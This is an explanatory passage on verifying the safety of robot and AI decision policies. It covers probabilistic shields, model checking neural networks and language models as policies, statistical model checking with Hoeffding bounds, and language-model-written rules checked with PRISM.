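A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces unacceptable ones. It works with any policy, including one that is still learning. For each state $s$, a model checker first computes $m(s)$, the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there. It also computes $m(s,a)$, the lowest failure probability if the robot starts with action $a$.

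A classical shield ensures that the robot never fails, provided it starts in a state from which failure is avoidable. It blocks an action only if the action could make failure unavoidable. But where every useful action carries some risk, this rule can block almost everything. A $\delta$-shield is more permissive and allows action $a$ if

$$
\delta\cdot m(s,a)\le m(s).
$$

With $\delta=0.5$, an action may have up to twice the lowest achievable risk. This rule works badly for the three-state robot because waiting forever has no risk, so $m(\text{start})=0$ and any $\delta$ above 0 blocks both routes.

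Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out the more serious problem that a $\delta$-shield doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions. At each one, it can go slowly and crash with probability 0.01, or go fast and crash with probability 0.02. Going slowly throughout gives a total crash probability of $1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$, which meets a limit of 0.1. But a shield with $\delta=0.5$ also allows the robot to go fast at every junction, which raises the total to $1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.183$.

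Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the failure probability and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their counterexample amounts to a robot that enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room, it can take a safe action or a dangerous one that always leads to failure, and the limit is 0.5. The two policies that fail in only one room are therefore acceptable. A shield that leaves both unchanged must allow the dangerous action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always fails. The robot enters only one room per run, so the shield can't observe what it would have done in the other.

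Their paper develops several compromises:

- An optimistic shield tracks how much avoidable risk the robot has taken and allows only the safest actions once this exceeds the limit. It offers only a weak safety guarantee.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything the robot might have done on other runs. It guarantees the limit, but in experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield.
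- A saturated shield permits as much as possible without breaking the limit. In the two-room example, it allows the dangerous action in one room and blocks it in the other.

No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly. Heck and colleagues approach one by starting with a strict shield and gradually permitting more actions based on recorded runs. The limit holds throughout, but a permissive shield can require many recorded decisions.

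### Checking a neural network state by state

Reinforcement learning produces a policy through trial and error, often as a neural network. Counting how often such a network agrees with an expert policy can be a misleading way to evaluate it. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) explains why using Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. A network that agrees with the expert in every state except one may still perform much worse if its action in that state leads into a hole.

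A model checker avoids this problem because it weights each mistake by how often the policy makes it and what happens next. COOL-MC, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with Storm, starts from the initial state, gets the network's action and adds the possible next states. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left, then passes the resulting chain to Storm. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and structure don't matter.

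*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reports such checks for three trained networks. On a 16-cell Frozen Lake, one network's policy could reach 14 states and fell into the water with probability 0.18. Another network, driving a taxi, never ran out of fuel. Building and checking its chain of 252 states took five seconds.

### Estimating the risk from simulated runs

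If the chain is too large to build, a tool can simulate the policy and count failures. This is called statistical model checking. It requires a fixed policy, because otherwise the simulator has no rule for choosing actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say the method suits properties over a limited number of steps, since the tool has to stop each run and classify it.

Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz applied the idea to neural networks and called the method deep statistical model checking. The simulator follows a JANI model and calls the network whenever it needs an action, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023). Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, where a car has to reach the finish quickly without hitting a wall.

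Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. Let $p$ be the true failure probability and $\hat p$ the share of $n$ independent runs that fail. Then

$$
\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.
$$

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. This gives

$$
n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\times 0.01^2}=\frac{5.298}{0.0002}\approx 26{,}500.
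$$

This number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, although each run may take longer in a larger model.

An error of 0.01 is too large for rare failures, however, because an estimate that imprecise can't distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from one of 0.005. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 2.65 million runs.

Sampling also can't determine whether a policy meets a limit when the true probability is very close to it. In 26,500 runs, the robot that takes the short route with probability 0.375 would crash about 1,325 times. The estimated crash probability would be near 0.05, with an error range from 0.04 to 0.06, so the designer couldn't tell whether the policy meets the limit of 0.05, whereas the exact calculation shows that it does.

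### Letting a language model choose each action

Gross and colleagues used the same state-by-state method to check large language models. For each state, one program writes a prompt describing the situation, and another extracts an action from the model's answer. They tested five open models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The table gives the probability of failure in three tasks, with the trained networks in the last row.

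| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timeout |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's policy for Frozen Lake never reaches the goal, even though its result looks best. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions. On this map, the agent can stay within four states without risking the water only if it keeps pushing up against the top edge, which makes it slide back and forth along the first row. As with the waiting robot, judging by failure probability alone makes a useless policy look safe.

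The language models were also slow. The tool had to wait for an answer in each state, so DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours on Frozen Lake, even though the chain had only 17 states. This method would therefore be impractical for much larger tasks. The results are weak evidence about more capable models, and Gross and colleagues didn't try to find the best prompts.

The guarantee covers one language model with its prompt and the program that reads its answers. The researchers fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same action. A deployed model that gives different answers to the same prompt, or remembers earlier steps, would have a different policy from the one they checked.

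### Letting a language model write reusable rules

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate a short list of rules that a robot can use on many maps, so the robot doesn't call the model during the run. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, doesn't hit a wall and can't make it slip into the path of a moving obstacle.

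In the main test, a robot has to visit three goals in order on a grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, and on each leg it must avoid a moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7.

PRISM checks the rules on a few small training maps. If a rule allows several moves, PRISM assumes the worst choice. The language model then receives the results, along with the states where runs most often go wrong and the rules that applied there. One early list of rules had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the first leg. The feedback identified a rule that allowed a move that risked slipping into the obstacle, and the language model added a condition to exclude such moves. A separate program then tries small edits to the best lists.

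The table shows the share of new test problems on which the rules met every requirement. The patterned grids share a layout, such as rooms joined by doors, and are larger than any training map. In Pac-Man, the player had to keep the probability of being caught at or below 0.56.

| Source of the policy | Random grids | Patterned grids | Long Pac-Man games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 89% | 0% |
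| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 94% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Decision trees, same features | 58% | 60% | 0% |

On the random grids, removing PRISM's feedback while keeping the same limit on attempts lowered Claude Haiku's share from 91% to 77%, about the same as for its first answers alone. On a model of a Mars rover, where the best actions hardly change between problems, the language models' rules and decision trees trained on the raw state variables all passed every test.

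The Pac-Man result is less clear-cut than the zeros make it look. For games of length 50, the limit was only 0.009 above the lowest achievable probability, so a policy had to be almost optimal to pass. Fixing a policy can also make a model much smaller. For games of length 100, PRISM couldn't build the full MDP, but it could check the rules, which reduced the model to 14.1 million states.

Checking an existing list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took 808 seconds. On the grids, computing a new policy with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a list. Writing a list therefore saves time overall only if the robot reuses it, and on 14-by-14 patterned grids the savings begin after about three maps.

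The robot uses a list on a new map only after PRISM has verified it there, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the language model being reliable. If no list passes, the system can postpone the run or, for problems with a single requirement, have PRISM compute a policy.

A verified list can still be dangerous, because the requirements allow the robot to hit the moving obstacle on up to 30% of runs on each leg. The guarantee also assumes that the transition probabilities are exact and that the software translates the rules into PRISM's language correctly. Arya and colleagues tested the translation on small models and compared PRISM's results with those of a second checker that doesn't use the translation. The results agreed to within one part in a million.
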